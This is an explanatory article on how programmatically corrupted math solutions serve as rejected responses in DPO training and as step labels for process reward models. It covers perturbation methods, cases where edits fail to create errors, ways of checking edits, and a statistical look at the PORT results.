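# Perturbed Math Solutions as Rejected Responses in Preference and Reward Model Training

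## What is a perturbed solution, and how is it used in training?

A perturbed solution is a correct step-by-step answer to a math problem, deliberately altered to contain an error. Researchers use such solutions to train language models, which write text one token (a word, a number or a fragment of either) at a time. A model can learn a good deal by imitating correct solutions, which is called supervised fine-tuning, but as the probability of good answers rises, the probability of bad ones tends to rise too. *Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to also train against wrong answers, and perturbing correct solutions is an easy way to produce them.

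One problem serves as the example throughout. Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and 3 packs of 15 pens, then gives away 20 items. How many items does she have left?

- S1: 4 × 12 = 48
- S2: 3 × 15 = 45
- S3: 48 + 45 = 93
- S4: 93 − 20 = 73

A program can make the solution wrong by changing one digit, so that S1 reads 4 × 12 = 58. It can leave the other steps alone, or it can carry the 58 forward, so that S3 becomes 58 + 45 = 103 and S4 becomes 103 − 20 = 83. An error carried through the later steps is called a propagated error. In both versions S1 is the first error, meaning the earliest step that does not follow from the problem and the steps before it. Other programs swap an operator, or delete or reorder steps.

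The correct solutions usually come from public datasets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, with solutions in ordinary prose. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 high-school competition problems with full solutions. *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Ling, Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced AQuA, a larger and less tidy set of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, most of them from crowdworkers, each with a written rationale.

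### Pairs for preference training

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same problem, a better one (the chosen response) and a worse one (the rejected response), and shifts the model towards the chosen one. A perturbed solution and its original already form such a pair. In the pencil example, the original solution is the chosen response and the version with 58 is the rejected one.

The standard method is direct preference optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023). Training minimizes this loss:

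$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w) - m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad m(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the whole response $y$, calculated as the product of its token probabilities. $p_0(y \mid x)$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy normally saved just after supervised fine-tuning. The logarithm of their ratio, $m(y)$, measures how far training has moved the model on that response, and it is positive if the response has become more likely. The constant $\beta$ scales these log-ratios and controls how far the model may drift from the reference. The function $\sigma$ maps the difference to a number between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

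Before the first update the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma(0)$ is one half, and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training then doubles the probability of the original pencil solution and halves that of the altered one. With $\beta = 0.2$, the difference in the bracket is 0.28, $\sigma$ gives 0.57, and the loss falls to 0.56. Each update pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and as Rafailov and colleagues show, it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in log-probability.

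A pair can cover the whole solution or a single step. In a single-step pair, the prompt contains the problem and the correct steps so far, and the two responses are different versions of the next step. For instance, if a program alters S3, the prompt contains the problem, S1 and S2, the chosen response is 48 + 45 = 93, and the rejected response might be 48 + 45 = 83. The loss has the same form, but the prompt $x$ now includes the earlier steps and each response is a single step. *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), which builds on this scheme, states explicitly that the pair excludes everything after the step being compared.

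Lai and colleagues argue for rejecting single steps because most wrong answers start out right. The first error often comes midway, so rejecting the entire answer also penalizes the correct steps before it. Their argument concerns wrong answers that a model writes from scratch. A perturbed solution shares every token with the original up to the edit, so those tokens contribute the same amount to both logarithms in the DPO loss and cancel exactly. Correct steps after the edit can still be penalized. In the whole-solution pencil pair, the rejected response contains 3 × 15 = 45, and training lowers the probability of writing that correct line after 4 × 12 = 58.

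*PORT* (Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid, 2024) has the only direct comparison on perturbed data between single-step pairs and pairs that run to the end of the solution. It made rejected steps from GSM8K by replacing each digit of a correct step with a random one, and trained an 11-billion-parameter model with DPO. The model solved 58.30% of the GSM8K test problems when trained on single-step pairs, and 57.01% when each response ran to the end of the solution, with the original later steps kept unchanged after the corrupted one. This supports the argument for single steps, but the gap is only about 17 problems out of 1,319, which is weak evidence by itself.

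### Labels for process reward models

Perturbed solutions can also help train a model that grades solutions. A process reward model (PRM) scores every step, whereas an outcome reward model gives the whole solution a single score. People use PRMs to pick the best of several candidate solutions or to provide the reward for training another model by reinforcement learning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), the PRM predicts the probability that each step is correct after the step's last token, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities.

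For training, each step needs a label, correct or incorrect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, give the usual loss, a cross-entropy summed over the $K$ steps of a solution (their printed formula lacks the minus sign):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left[\, y_i \log r_i + (1 - y_i) \log (1 - r_i) \,\right]$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 if step $i$ is correct and 0 if it is not, and $r_i$ is the score, between 0 and 1, that the PRM gives the step. The left-hand term applies only to correct steps, for which the loss shrinks as $r_i$ approaches 1. The right-hand term applies only to incorrect steps, for which the loss shrinks as $r_i$ approaches 0. If the PRM gives the incorrect line 4 × 12 = 58 a score of 0.9, that line adds 2.30 to the loss, compared with 0.11 at a score of 0.1.

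The labels become awkward after the first error. In the propagated version of the pencil solution, S3 reads 58 + 45 = 103. The addition is right and the total is wrong, and a case exists for either label. A common answer is to label nothing beyond the first error. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, write this into the training objective. For a solution whose first error is at step $j$, the quantity to maximize is

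$$\log (1 - r_j) + \sum_{t<j} \log r_t ,$$

which is the cross-entropy above with the sign reversed and the later steps cut off. Lightman and colleagues stopped at the same point for other reasons, chiefly to keep a fair comparison with outcome reward models and to hold down the work of labelling. Under this rule the original pencil solution supplies four steps with the label "correct", and the altered one supplies a single step, S1, with the label "incorrect".

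Finding the first error is a stricter task than judging steps one at a time. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) tested five general language models on 100 synthetic chains of logical reasoning, each seven to ten steps long. Gemini-3.1 did best, scoring 0.941 on classifying steps as valid or invalid and 0.825 on locating the first error. GPT-5 dropped from 0.866 to 0.575. Some drop is inevitable because one wrong verdict on an earlier step makes the location wrong, so the gap need not reflect a separate skill. But it does mean that a process reward model (PRM) can classify most steps correctly and still often misplace the first error.

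### Why people use programs

The first alternative to a program is human annotation. Lightman and colleagues paid for about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to build PRM800K, and describe the cost of human feedback as a constraint on their experiments. Annotators also often disagree. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a test set of 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to Olympiad level, in which experts marked the earliest error or certified that there was none. Language models wrote all the solutions, and no errors were inserted. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and could see the reference answers. Three of them checked each solution at first, and up to five did if they disagreed, but about 30% of the solutions were still discarded because too few annotators agreed. On the hardest problems, the first three annotators agreed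 on fewer than half of the flawed solutions that were kept.

Sampling can replace the human labeller. Wang and colleagues had a second model finish the solution eight times from each step, and they labelled the step good if at least one attempt reached the known final answer. This takes a great deal of computing, with eight continuations for each step across roughly 440,000 solutions. The label also measures whether the model can still reach the answer, which is slightly different from whether the step is correct. A model that continues from 4 × 12 = 58 may go back to 48 in the next line and reach the correct answer, 73, so the false step is labelled good.

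Using a program to edit a correct solution avoids both problems, provided that the edit really does produce an error. The location of the mistake is known because the program put it there. The supply is also nearly unlimited. Lahlou and colleagues obtained about 34,000 solution steps from the GSM8K training set, and every step that contains digits can be corrupted in many ways. Chi and Wang's method also controls the type of error. It takes a correct chain of logical steps, corrupts one, checks that the corrupted step cannot be derived from the steps before it, and recomputes everything after it. The correct and corrupted solutions then have identical steps up to a first error whose position and type are known, which neither human labels nor sampling can guarantee. Chi and Wang acknowledge that the main weakness is that errors from a fixed set of templates may not cover the range of mistakes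 models make when they reason freely.

### What the training signal leaves open

Both losses depend only on the probabilities or scores that a model outputs, not on how it computed them. Two models that prefer the original pencil solution to the altered one can therefore have exactly the same loss on this pair, even if only one checks the arithmetic. One multiplies 4 by 12, gets 48, and penalizes 58. The other does no multiplication and penalizes 58 because it looks out of place, perhaps because S3 uses 48. This second model relies on a shortcut, a surface clue that separates correct from incorrect training examples without any check of the mathematics.

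A training example from Lahlou and colleagues illustrates the worry. The correct step is 48/2 = 24, and the corrupted step is 32/4 = 19. The division is wrong, but a model could reject the step just because 32 appears nowhere in the problem. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues raised a similar suspicion about verifiers, which are models that judge whole solutions. They had trained theirs on other models' answers, and found that a verifier much smaller than the model it graded still worked well. They suggested that it might be relying on "relatively coarse heuristics" rather than a thorough check.

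The difference between the two models matters when the mistakes no longer come from a program. Suppose a student overlooks the 3 packs, counts only 15 pens, and writes 48 + 15 = 63 and then 63 − 20 = 43. Every equation is true and no number looks unusual. The model that looks for unusual numbers would miss the mistake, and so would the model that multiplies, unless it also checks each step against the problem.

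## How does a program alter a solution, and is the result always wrong?

Programs altered bare mathematical expressions before they altered whole worked solutions. *Generate & Rank* (Shen and colleagues, 2021) trained a model both to turn a word problem into an expression and to rank candidate expressions, so that it would learn to avoid small slips. Some of the wrong candidates came from a program that disturbed the correct expression. The program treated the expression as a tree, with numbers at the tips and an operator at each fork. For the pencil problem the expression is (4 × 12 + 3 × 15) − 20, and the program's four operations would change it like this:

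- Expand puts a small expression in place of a number. If 20 becomes 20 + 3, the answer drops from 73 to 70.
- Edit changes one number or operator. If the plus sign becomes a minus sign, the answer is −17.
- Delete removes a number together with the operator that attached it. Without the 20, the answer is 93.
- Swap exchanges the two sides of an operator. Around the minus sign this gives 20 − 93, which is −73.

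Swapping the numbers around a multiplication sign doesn't change the value, because 4 × 12 and 12 × 4 are both 48. *Generate & Rank* therefore compared the value of each altered expression with the correct answer before treating it as wrong. That check is enough for an expression, which has only one value. But a worked solution can contain a false line and still end in the correct answer, 73, or reach a wrong answer even though every line is true.

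Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, altered whole steps as well as expressions. To test automatic scores for written reasoning, they took correct solutions from six datasets and altered half of them. Their program repeated, removed, shuffled, swapped or negated steps, and in the math datasets it also shuffled or randomly replaced numbers and operators. Later generators mostly use some of these operations. The table shows the main ones applied to the pencil example. A grounding error here is a line that does not match the problem, whether or not its arithmetic is right.

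| Operation | Altered line | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a result | 4 × 12 = 58 | arithmetic |
| Replace an operand, keep the result | 4 × 15 = 48 | arithmetic and grounding |
| Replace an operand, recompute | 4 × 15 = 60 | grounding |
| Replace every digit at random | 7 × 30 = 16 | usually arithmetic and grounding |
| Change an operator, keep the result | 48 − 45 = 93 | arithmetic and grounding |
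| Change an operator, recompute | 48 − 45 = 3 | grounding |
| Swap operands, keep the result | 20 − 93 = 73 | arithmetic |
| Delete a step | no S2 | missing justification |
| Reorder steps | S3 before S1 | order |

### Changing the numbers

The most dependable way for a program to introduce an error is to replace the result of an equation. In 4 × 12 = 48, the left side has only one value, so any other value on the right makes the equation false. Programs choose the new number in different ways. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, used near misses, moving a number by one or two, swapping two of its digits, or changing a single digit, such as 48 to 58. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, give an example in which 6 × 2 = 12 becomes 6 × 2 = 10.41722. The problem is about students in a class, so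 the fractional result is obviously wrong even without multiplying.

Changing a number in a statement that isn't an equation may leave the statement true. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested systems that translate reasoning steps into formal mathematics, and they used a program as one of two ways to make false steps. The program changed the last number in a step by up to half its size, and it also swapped an arithmetic or comparison operator where it could. They report that the result was occasionally still true, as when "17 is odd" became "13 is odd". The two edits can also cancel each other. If 10 becomes 6 and "less than" becomes "greater than", the true statement 7 < 10 turns into the true statement 7 > 6. When neither edit applied, the program negated the step, if necessary by putting "It is false that" in front of it, which always makes a true statement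 false.

Changing several numbers at once carries a similar risk. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) corrupted GSM8K solutions by shifting integers by one, doubling them or halving them, until half of the statements were incorrect. If such a program doubled all three numbers in S3, it would produce 96 + 90 = 186, which is a true sum but still a bad step, because Maya doesn't have 96 pencils or 90 pens.

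Replacing an operand is the direct way to produce a grounding error. If the program changes only the operand, S1 becomes 4 × 15 = 48, and the multiplication is false. If it also recomputes the result, S1 becomes 4 × 15 = 60, and the only error is that a box holds 12 pencils, not 15. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to check the problem to find the error. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Beam Search*, made errors of this kind to train a verifier by replacing a number on the left side of an equation with a random number or one from the earlier text. In their example, Randy spends $10 on lunch and then a quarter of his remaining money on a $5 ice cream. The correct step is 5 × 4 = 20, and the altered one is 10 × 4 = 40. They describe this as a minor error that is hard for models to detect. Misra and colleagues use separate types of edit for numbers that appear nowhere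 in the problem and numbers that do appear but belong elsewhere.

An operand edit can also produce a valid step by accident. Suppose the program replaces the 93 in S4 with 48 and recomputes, so that the line reads 48 − 20 = 28. The line is wrong as the end of the solution, but it is defensible as a single next step, because one can take the 20 items from the pencils and then add the 45 pens to get 73 again. If it served as the rejected response in a single-step pair, the model would be trained against a valid step. The line would be plainly false if it also said "28 items left in total".

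When Lahlou and colleagues replace the digits of a step, they draw each new digit uniformly from 0 to 9. They skip steps without digits and redraw if the altered step is identical to the original. The altered step therefore always differs from the original, but it may still be correct.

The line 4 × 12 = 48 shows how much that matters. It has five digits, so there are 100,000 equally likely outcomes, each with a one-digit number times a two-digit number on the left and a two-digit number on the right. Leading zeros are allowed. If the one-digit number is $a$, and $a$ is at least 1, the product fits into two digits for $\lfloor 99/a \rfloor + 1$ values of the other factor. If $a$ is 0, it fits for all 100. Each product that fits has exactly one matching right-hand side, so the number of true equations is

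$$100 + \sum_{a=1}^{9} \left( \left\lfloor \frac{99}{a} \right\rfloor + 1 \right) = 386 ,$$

or about 0.4% of the outcomes. One of the 386 is the original line, which the program rejects. Nearly all the others multiply the wrong numbers. For example, 2 × 24 = 48 is true, but nothing in the problem comes in packs of 24. The exception is 3 × 15 = 45, which is S2 and, as a bare equation, a perfectly good first step.

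Shorter lines have a higher rate of true equations. S3 and S4 each have six digits, and 5,050 of the million possible outcomes for each are true, about 0.5%. A line such as 2 + 3 = 5 has three digits, and 55 of its 1,000 possible outcomes are true, or 5.5%. Checking only for a difference is therefore a small flaw on most solutions and a larger one on very easy problems. Even on those problems, most of the true equations use the wrong numbers.

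Pure arithmetic errors almost never occur. Only 99 of the 100,000 outcomes keep 4 × 12 on the left and change only the result. In almost all the others, the left side changes too, so the training data rarely pairs the right multiplication with the wrong product.

### Changing operators and swapping operands

Changing an operator has much the same effect as changing an operand. If the program keeps the old result, S3 becomes 48 − 45 = 93, which is false. If it recomputes the result, S3 becomes 48 − 45 = 3, which is a correct subtraction where the problem calls for addition. Some changes leave the value the same, such as replacing 2 + 2 with 2 × 2, or multiplication by 1 with division by 1. The new line may still misdescribe the problem. If someone buys 2 apples and 2 pears, 2 × 2 = 4 gives the right number by the wrong method, and whether to label it "incorrect" depends on whether the label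 applies to the number or the method.

Golovneva and colleagues also shuffled all the operators in a solution. The pencil solution has two multiplications, one addition and one subtraction, which can be arranged in 12 distinct ways. Without a check that the order had changed, a shuffle would reproduce the original solution one time in 12.

Swapping operands fails to introduce an error much more often. Addition and multiplication give the same result in either order, so three of the four steps are still correct (12 × 4 = 48, 15 × 3 = 45 and 45 + 48 = 93). Only S4 becomes false, because 20 − 93 is −73. The wording can matter here too, since "12 boxes of 4 pencils" contradicts the problem even though the product is right.

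Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, took the opposite view, arguing that any change to a number or symbol disrupts a correct solution. But swapping the factors in 12 × 4 leaves the product unchanged. They prompted a language model to edit its own correct steps by replacing, swapping or deleting a few tokens. They then kept only the edited steps that were close to the original by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. This filter keeps the edits small but doesn't test whether the edited steps are wrong. The share of correct steps mislabeled as wrong may well be low, because a model that understands the request will usually avoid a swap that has no effect, but neither the argument nor the filter establishes that.

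### Deleting and reordering steps

Without S2, the pencil solution reads 4 × 12 = 48, then 48 + 45 = 93, then 93 − 20 = 73. Every line and the final answer are correct. The 45 is unexplained, but 3 × 15 is easy mental arithmetic, and many people would write the solution this way. A teacher who wants full working could take off a mark. Under the definition of a first error, there is nothing to label, because 48 + 45 = 93 still follows from the problem. If S4 is deleted instead, the solution stops at 93, so its answer is wrong even though every line is correct.

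Golovneva and colleagues found that removed steps were the hardest of their alterations to detect. Some of their scores use only the problem and the solution, without a correct solution for comparison. Each of the other alterations was detected by at least one of these scores, but none reliably detected a removed step. This fits the pencil example, where the deletion leaves no false statement to find.

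Missing steps are nonetheless common in solutions that models write. Golovneva and colleagues had expert annotators examine GPT-3's answers to GSM8K problems, and the annotators marked a missing step in 81 answers and an arithmetic error in 7. They counted a step as missing when the solution lacked information required for the correct answer, which is more serious than an unexplained 45. Misra and colleagues use an edit closer to this, which drops part of a calculation and recomputes the rest, so that 12 × 3 / 2 = 18 becomes 12 × 3 = 36. The equivalent in the pencil problem is to leave out the pens and finish with 48 − 20 = 28, which is an error by any standard.

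Repeating a step does even less damage than deleting one. *MAMath-Bench* (2026), a test of systems in which several models work on a math problem together, counts repeated steps as a reasoning defect. A solution that states 3 × 15 = 45 twice is needlessly long, which may be a reason to prefer the original, but a process reward model should not learn that the second copy is false.

A new order is wrong if it puts a step before another step whose result it uses. S3 uses the results of S1 and S2, and S4 uses the result of S3. Only two of the 24 possible orders are therefore valid, the original and the one that swaps S1 and S2. A random order other than the original has a 1 in 23 chance of being valid.

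Smaller rearrangements are more likely to leave the solution valid. In the pencil solution, one of the three possible exchanges of neighbouring steps is harmless. Zhu and colleagues made order errors by replacing the correct next step with a later one. The pencil solution allows six such substitutions. One of them, S2 in place of S1, is valid, and another, S3 in place of S2, just skips a line. *ReCEval* (2023), a method for scoring reasoning, and *MAMath-Bench* avoid the harmless cases by exchanging two steps only if one depends on the other.

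Even these swaps leave every equation true. If S3 comes first, 48 + 45 = 93 is still correct, but it uses two numbers before they have been calculated. A strict grader would reject it for that, while a lenient one could treat it as leaving two easy multiplications unstated, as with the missing S2.

### Carrying the error forward

A program that changes S1 to 4 × 12 = 58 can carry the error into later steps, so that the final answer becomes 83. It can also leave the later steps unchanged, so that S3 still uses 48 and the answer is still 73.

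The choice also affects what a label for the later steps would mean. S2 is correct in both versions. For S3 and S4 the verdict depends on the question:

| Line | Is its own arithmetic right? | Does it agree with the earlier lines? | Is it right for the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpropagated S3: 48 + 45 = 93 | yes | no | yes |
| Unpropagated S4: 93 − 20 = 73 | yes | yes | yes |
| Propagated S3: 58 + 45 = 103 | yes | yes | no |
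| Propagated S4: 103 − 20 = 83 | yes | yes | no |

Golovneva and colleagues told their annotators to judge the arithmetic of each step in isolation and to ignore errors from earlier steps. Under that rule, all four lines are correct. If each line must agree with the earlier lines, only the unpropagated S3 fails, because it uses 48 where S1 gives 58. If each line must be right for the problem, both propagated lines fail. Labelling nothing after the first error avoids the question, as does using single-step pairs.

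A pipeline that grades whole solutions by comparing their final answers with a key would accept the unpropagated version, because its answer is still correct. Besides the fully propagated version, Misra and colleagues deliberately make solutions with false working and the correct answer, and others with correct working and a false answer, so that they can study errors in the working and errors in the answer separately.

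Here is a simple generator for propagated errors. It assumes that each step is stored as an operator, its operands and a result, and that an operand taken from an earlier step is stored as a reference to that step.

```
function alter(steps, answer):
    repeat up to 20 times:
        new = copy of steps
        k = random position in new
        new[k].result = near_miss(new[k].result)    # 48 -> 58
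        for each later step j, in order:
            update operands taken from earlier steps  # 48 -> 58 in S3
            new[j].result = compute(new[j])           # 58 + 45 = 103
        if the last result in new differs from answer:
            return new, first_error = k
    return nothing
```

The test at the end is necessary because a later step can remove the error, for example by multiplying by zero or rounding to the nearest hundred. If the question were whether Maya has more than 50 items left, the answer would be yes with either 73 or 83.

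Real solutions are text, so the program first has to trace where each number came from. Misra and colleagues do this with regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The program selects an equation, changes it, and looks for its old result in later equations. This fails when the writer skipped a step, because the result never appears again. They could alter 6,913 of 7,473 GSM8K training solutions, or 92.5%. The method drops solutions that leave something implicit, so the other 560 were not a random sample.

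Plain text replacement is cruder because it recomputes nothing. To make a wrong answer look consistent, Taşaltı and colleagues replaced the correct final value with the same wrong number wherever it occurred. In the pencil solution, S4 would become 93 − 20 = 74 and the answer would be 74. The two would match, but S4 would be false. Replacement by value can also change unrelated numbers. If the correct answer had been 20, the same edit would have changed the number of items that Maya gave away.

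A language model can make the entire alteration from a prompt. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) uses a prompt that requires exactly one natural-looking error that changes the final answer, with all other steps identical to the original. These requirements conflict unless the error is in the last step. In the prompt's own example, 2 oranges at $3 each come to $5, and the last step also changes because the total goes from $14 to $13. A model that followed the example would carry the error through to the final answer, while one that strictly kept the other steps identical would leave the old answer in place.

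There is some indirect evidence that the edits by Misra and colleagues produce errors. They trained a model to imitate the altered solutions, to see whether later reinforcement learning would repair the damage. Before reinforcement learning, average accuracy on the GSM8K test fell from 43.61% when none of the training solutions were altered to 13.80% when all of them were, counting a problem as solved if either of two attempts was right. The average also includes runs in which only the final answer was false, so the drop doesn't measure how often the edited steps were wrong.

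### Checking that the edit produced an error

If a program labels a correct solution or step as wrong, the result is a false negative, and training on it teaches the model to avoid something correct. *Generate & Rank* used the simplest safeguard, which is to keep an edited solution only if the propagated edit changes the final answer. Such a solution must contain an error somewhere, because correct working cannot end in 83 when the right answer is 73. This filter also discards some real errors, such as 2 × 24 = 48, which leads to 73 like the original, but it only loses data and does not add bad labels.

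A wrong answer does not always show where the error is. Suppose S1 changes to 3 × 15 = 45 and the program carries this forward, giving 45 + 45 = 90 and then 90 − 20 = 70. The new S1 is valid as a bare equation. The first error is in S3, which counts the pens twice and leaves out the pencils, so the label "first error at S1" would be false. Comparing answers also cannot detect unpropagated edits or most deletions, because they leave the answer unchanged.

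A calculator can check each line separately. This is easy with GSM8K, whose solutions repeat each calculation in machine-readable form between double angle brackets. A false equation is always an error, but a true one may be either harmless, like 12 × 4 = 48, or a grounding error, like 4 × 15 = 60. Discarding every true equation would remove the grounding errors, which a model cannot reject by arithmetic alone. It is better to also compare the operands with the original, and to discard a true equation only if it uses the same numbers and operator in a different order.

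Checking a step with variables requires symbolic algebra. If an edit turns 2(x + 3) = 2x + 6 into 2(x + 3) = 6 + 2x, the software subtracts one side from the other, simplifies the difference to zero, and reports that the equation still holds. Some equations hold only under certain conditions, such as √(x²) = x, which requires that x is not negative, so the software also needs any assumptions about x given in the problem. It has no direct way to check a claim in words, such as "13 is odd".

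To delete or reorder steps, the program needs a dependency graph, which records which steps use which results. The graph for the pencil solution has three arrows, from S1 to S3, from S2 to S3 and from S3 to S4. A new order is an error only if it puts a step before one that it depends on. Cornish and colleagues had GPT-5.2 extract graphs of this kind from the error-free solutions in ProcessBench. They checked 210 steps by hand and found the graph correct for all the GSM8K steps and for 94.2% to 96.7% of those from the three harder datasets. The mistakes included missing and superfluous arrows. A superfluous arrow is worse for a program that reorders steps, because it makes a harmless order look wrong, while a missing arrow only hides an order that the program could have used. For errors of order or direction, Chi and Wang replace their usual derivability check with a test of the structure,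 since the statement itself may still be true.

Language models can also be used to check whether an edit worked. Cornish and colleagues did this for their main set of altered steps, which they generated by prompting GPT-5.2, not with the program described earlier. On average, three models judged the edits effective in 97.8% of 12,784 steps. On a sample of 219, human annotators agreed with one of the judges, GPT-5.2, 95.9% of the time. In seven of the nine disagreements, GPT-5.2 labeled the edit a failure and the human labeled it a success. The true share of failed edits is therefore probably no higher than the 2.2% implied by the judges' average.

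Judges do much worse on whole solutions. Taşaltı and colleagues changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions to exam and competition problems, leaving the final answer unchanged. Three language models accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered solutions, compared with 93%, 98% and 90% of the originals. Some of these acceptances may be reasonable, because a long solution can contain numbers that no later step uses. But a judge that accepts both versions equally often cannot show whether a generator's edit produced an error.

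A formal proof is the most rigorous way to check whether an altered step is false. A model translates the step into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. A prover then looks for a proof of the statement or of its negation. If it proves the negation, the step is false, and if it proves the statement, the step is still true, but often it can prove neither. The result applies to the altered step only if the Lean translation is faithful.

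Cornish and colleagues tested eight systems on this translation and found that the four specialised ones often turned false steps into provable statements. They call this silent correction. In one case the program had changed 45 to 51, and Kimina, one of these systems, declared x to be a natural number when it should have been real. The step assumed that 3 to the power x equals 5. No natural number satisfies this, and any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A generator that relied on this check would discard a real error. General-purpose models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made this kind of mistake much less often.

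Silent correction also makes it hard to tell how often programmed edits fail. When Cornish and colleagues switched from prompted edits to programmed ones, the share of altered steps that Goedel, another specialised system, turned into provable statements rose by about 9 to 11 percentage points on the three harder datasets. They think the programmed edits are more formulaic and so easier for a strong model to notice and repair. The program may also have left more of the statements true, so that Goedel was simply translating them correctly. The rise was at most 5 points for the other three specialised systems, which suggests that this was not the main cause but does not rule it out, because two of them, Kimina and Herald, left many more steps undecided.

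## Does training against corrupted digits improve problem solving?

Replacing the digits in a solution step at random nearly always makes the step wrong, but a wrong step isn't necessarily useful for training. *PORT* (Lahlou et al., NAACL 2025) tested whether DPO with such steps as the rejected responses helps a model solve more problems. It is the clearest test of a purely mechanical rule, because the program that changes the digits ignores what the numbers mean and which mistakes a model is likely to make. The model solved more problems after training, but it is less certain how much of the gain came from the wrong digits. Nobody tested whether the model had become better at checking solutions.

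### The experiment

Lahlou and colleagues started from Falcon2-11B, a general-purpose model. They split the solutions to the 7,473 GSM8K training problems into 34,197 single-sentence steps, an average of 4.57 per solution, and made each step a separate training example.

Training began with three epochs of supervised fine-tuning on all the steps. One epoch of DPO followed, using only steps that contained digits, each paired with a copy that had random digits instead. DPO used the fine-tuned model as the reference and a β of 0.2.

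One problem asks how many clips Natalia sold in April and May. In the second step of the solution, the program changed 48 + 24 = 72 to 25 + 98 = 12. The last step only states the answer, 72, which the program changed to 13. That step has no arithmetic, so a model can reject 13 just by copying the number from the line before. Every solution ends with a line like this, and these lines make up more than a fifth of all steps.

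All four tests were scored only on the final answer. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and AQuA has 254. ARC-Challenge has 1,172 multiple-choice science questions. In the fourth test, the model joins the last letters of several words. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the first three.

| Model | GSM8K | AQuA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon2-11B | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
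| After supervised fine-tuning | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| After DPO | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |
| After DPO with three rejected versions of each step | 59.29 | 33.07 | 76.79 |

Supervised fine-tuning added about 10 correct answers on GSM8K, and DPO added another 46. No training examples came from AQuA, where fine-tuning lost 2 correct answers and DPO then added 11. Scores on ARC hardly changed, and Lahlou and colleagues suspect that it requires different skills. Using three rejected versions of each step added 5 more correct answers on GSM8K but lost 5 on AQuA, so the benefit of extra corrupted versions is unclear.

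On the last-letter test, accuracy rose from 16.67% for the original model to 18.67% after DPO, which Lahlou and colleagues describe as a 12% relative gain. The test has 500 questions, but no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 16.67%. The figures would fit a subset of 150 questions, in which case the gain would be three correct answers.

### How much of the gain could be chance?

A model's score depends partly on which questions happen to be in the test. If the model answers a fraction $s$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error gives the typical size of this variation. The second formula gives the standard error of the difference between two scores:

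$$\mathrm{SE}(s) = \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\Delta} = \sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)}{n} + \frac{s_2(1-s_2)}{n}}$$

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, use formulas of this form to judge whether a benchmark still separates the best models, though they deliberately put in a much smaller effective $n$. With the actual number of questions, the standard error of a single score here is about 1.4 percentage points on GSM8K and 2.9 to 3.0 points on AQuA. For the gain of DPO over supervised fine-tuning, the results are:

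| Test | Gain (points) | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.48 | 1.93 | −0.3 to 7.3 |
| AQuA | 4.33 | 4.16 | −3.8 to 12.5 |

By this measure, the GSM8K gain falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the AQuA gain is no larger than noise.

The calculation is too pessimistic, however, because it assumes the two models answered separate sets of questions. They answered the same ones, so the standard error of the gain depends on how often only one of them was right. Suppose this happened on 264 of the GSM8K problems, a fifth of the test, with DPO right on 155 and fine-tuning right on 109. The standard error is then about $\sqrt{264}$, or 16 problems, so the gain of 46 is clearly significant. It would remain significant with up to about 550 such problems. The actual number is probably well below that, because one model is a lightly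 retrained copy of the other.

The limit is stricter on AQuA, where a gain of 11 is significant only if there were at most 31 questions out of 254 that just one of the models got right, for example with DPO alone right on 21 and fine-tuning alone right on 10. Each question has five options, so random guessing would score 20%, and both models score only about a third. Many of their correct answers are probably lucky guesses, which even slight retraining can flip. Lahlou and colleagues report only the totals, so the number of questions that just one model got right is unknown for both tests.

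These standard errors also leave out differences between training runs. DPO with single-step pairs scores 58.91% in the main results and 58.30% in a later comparison, with no explanation for the difference. The difference is only 8 problems, but it is a sixth of the gain.

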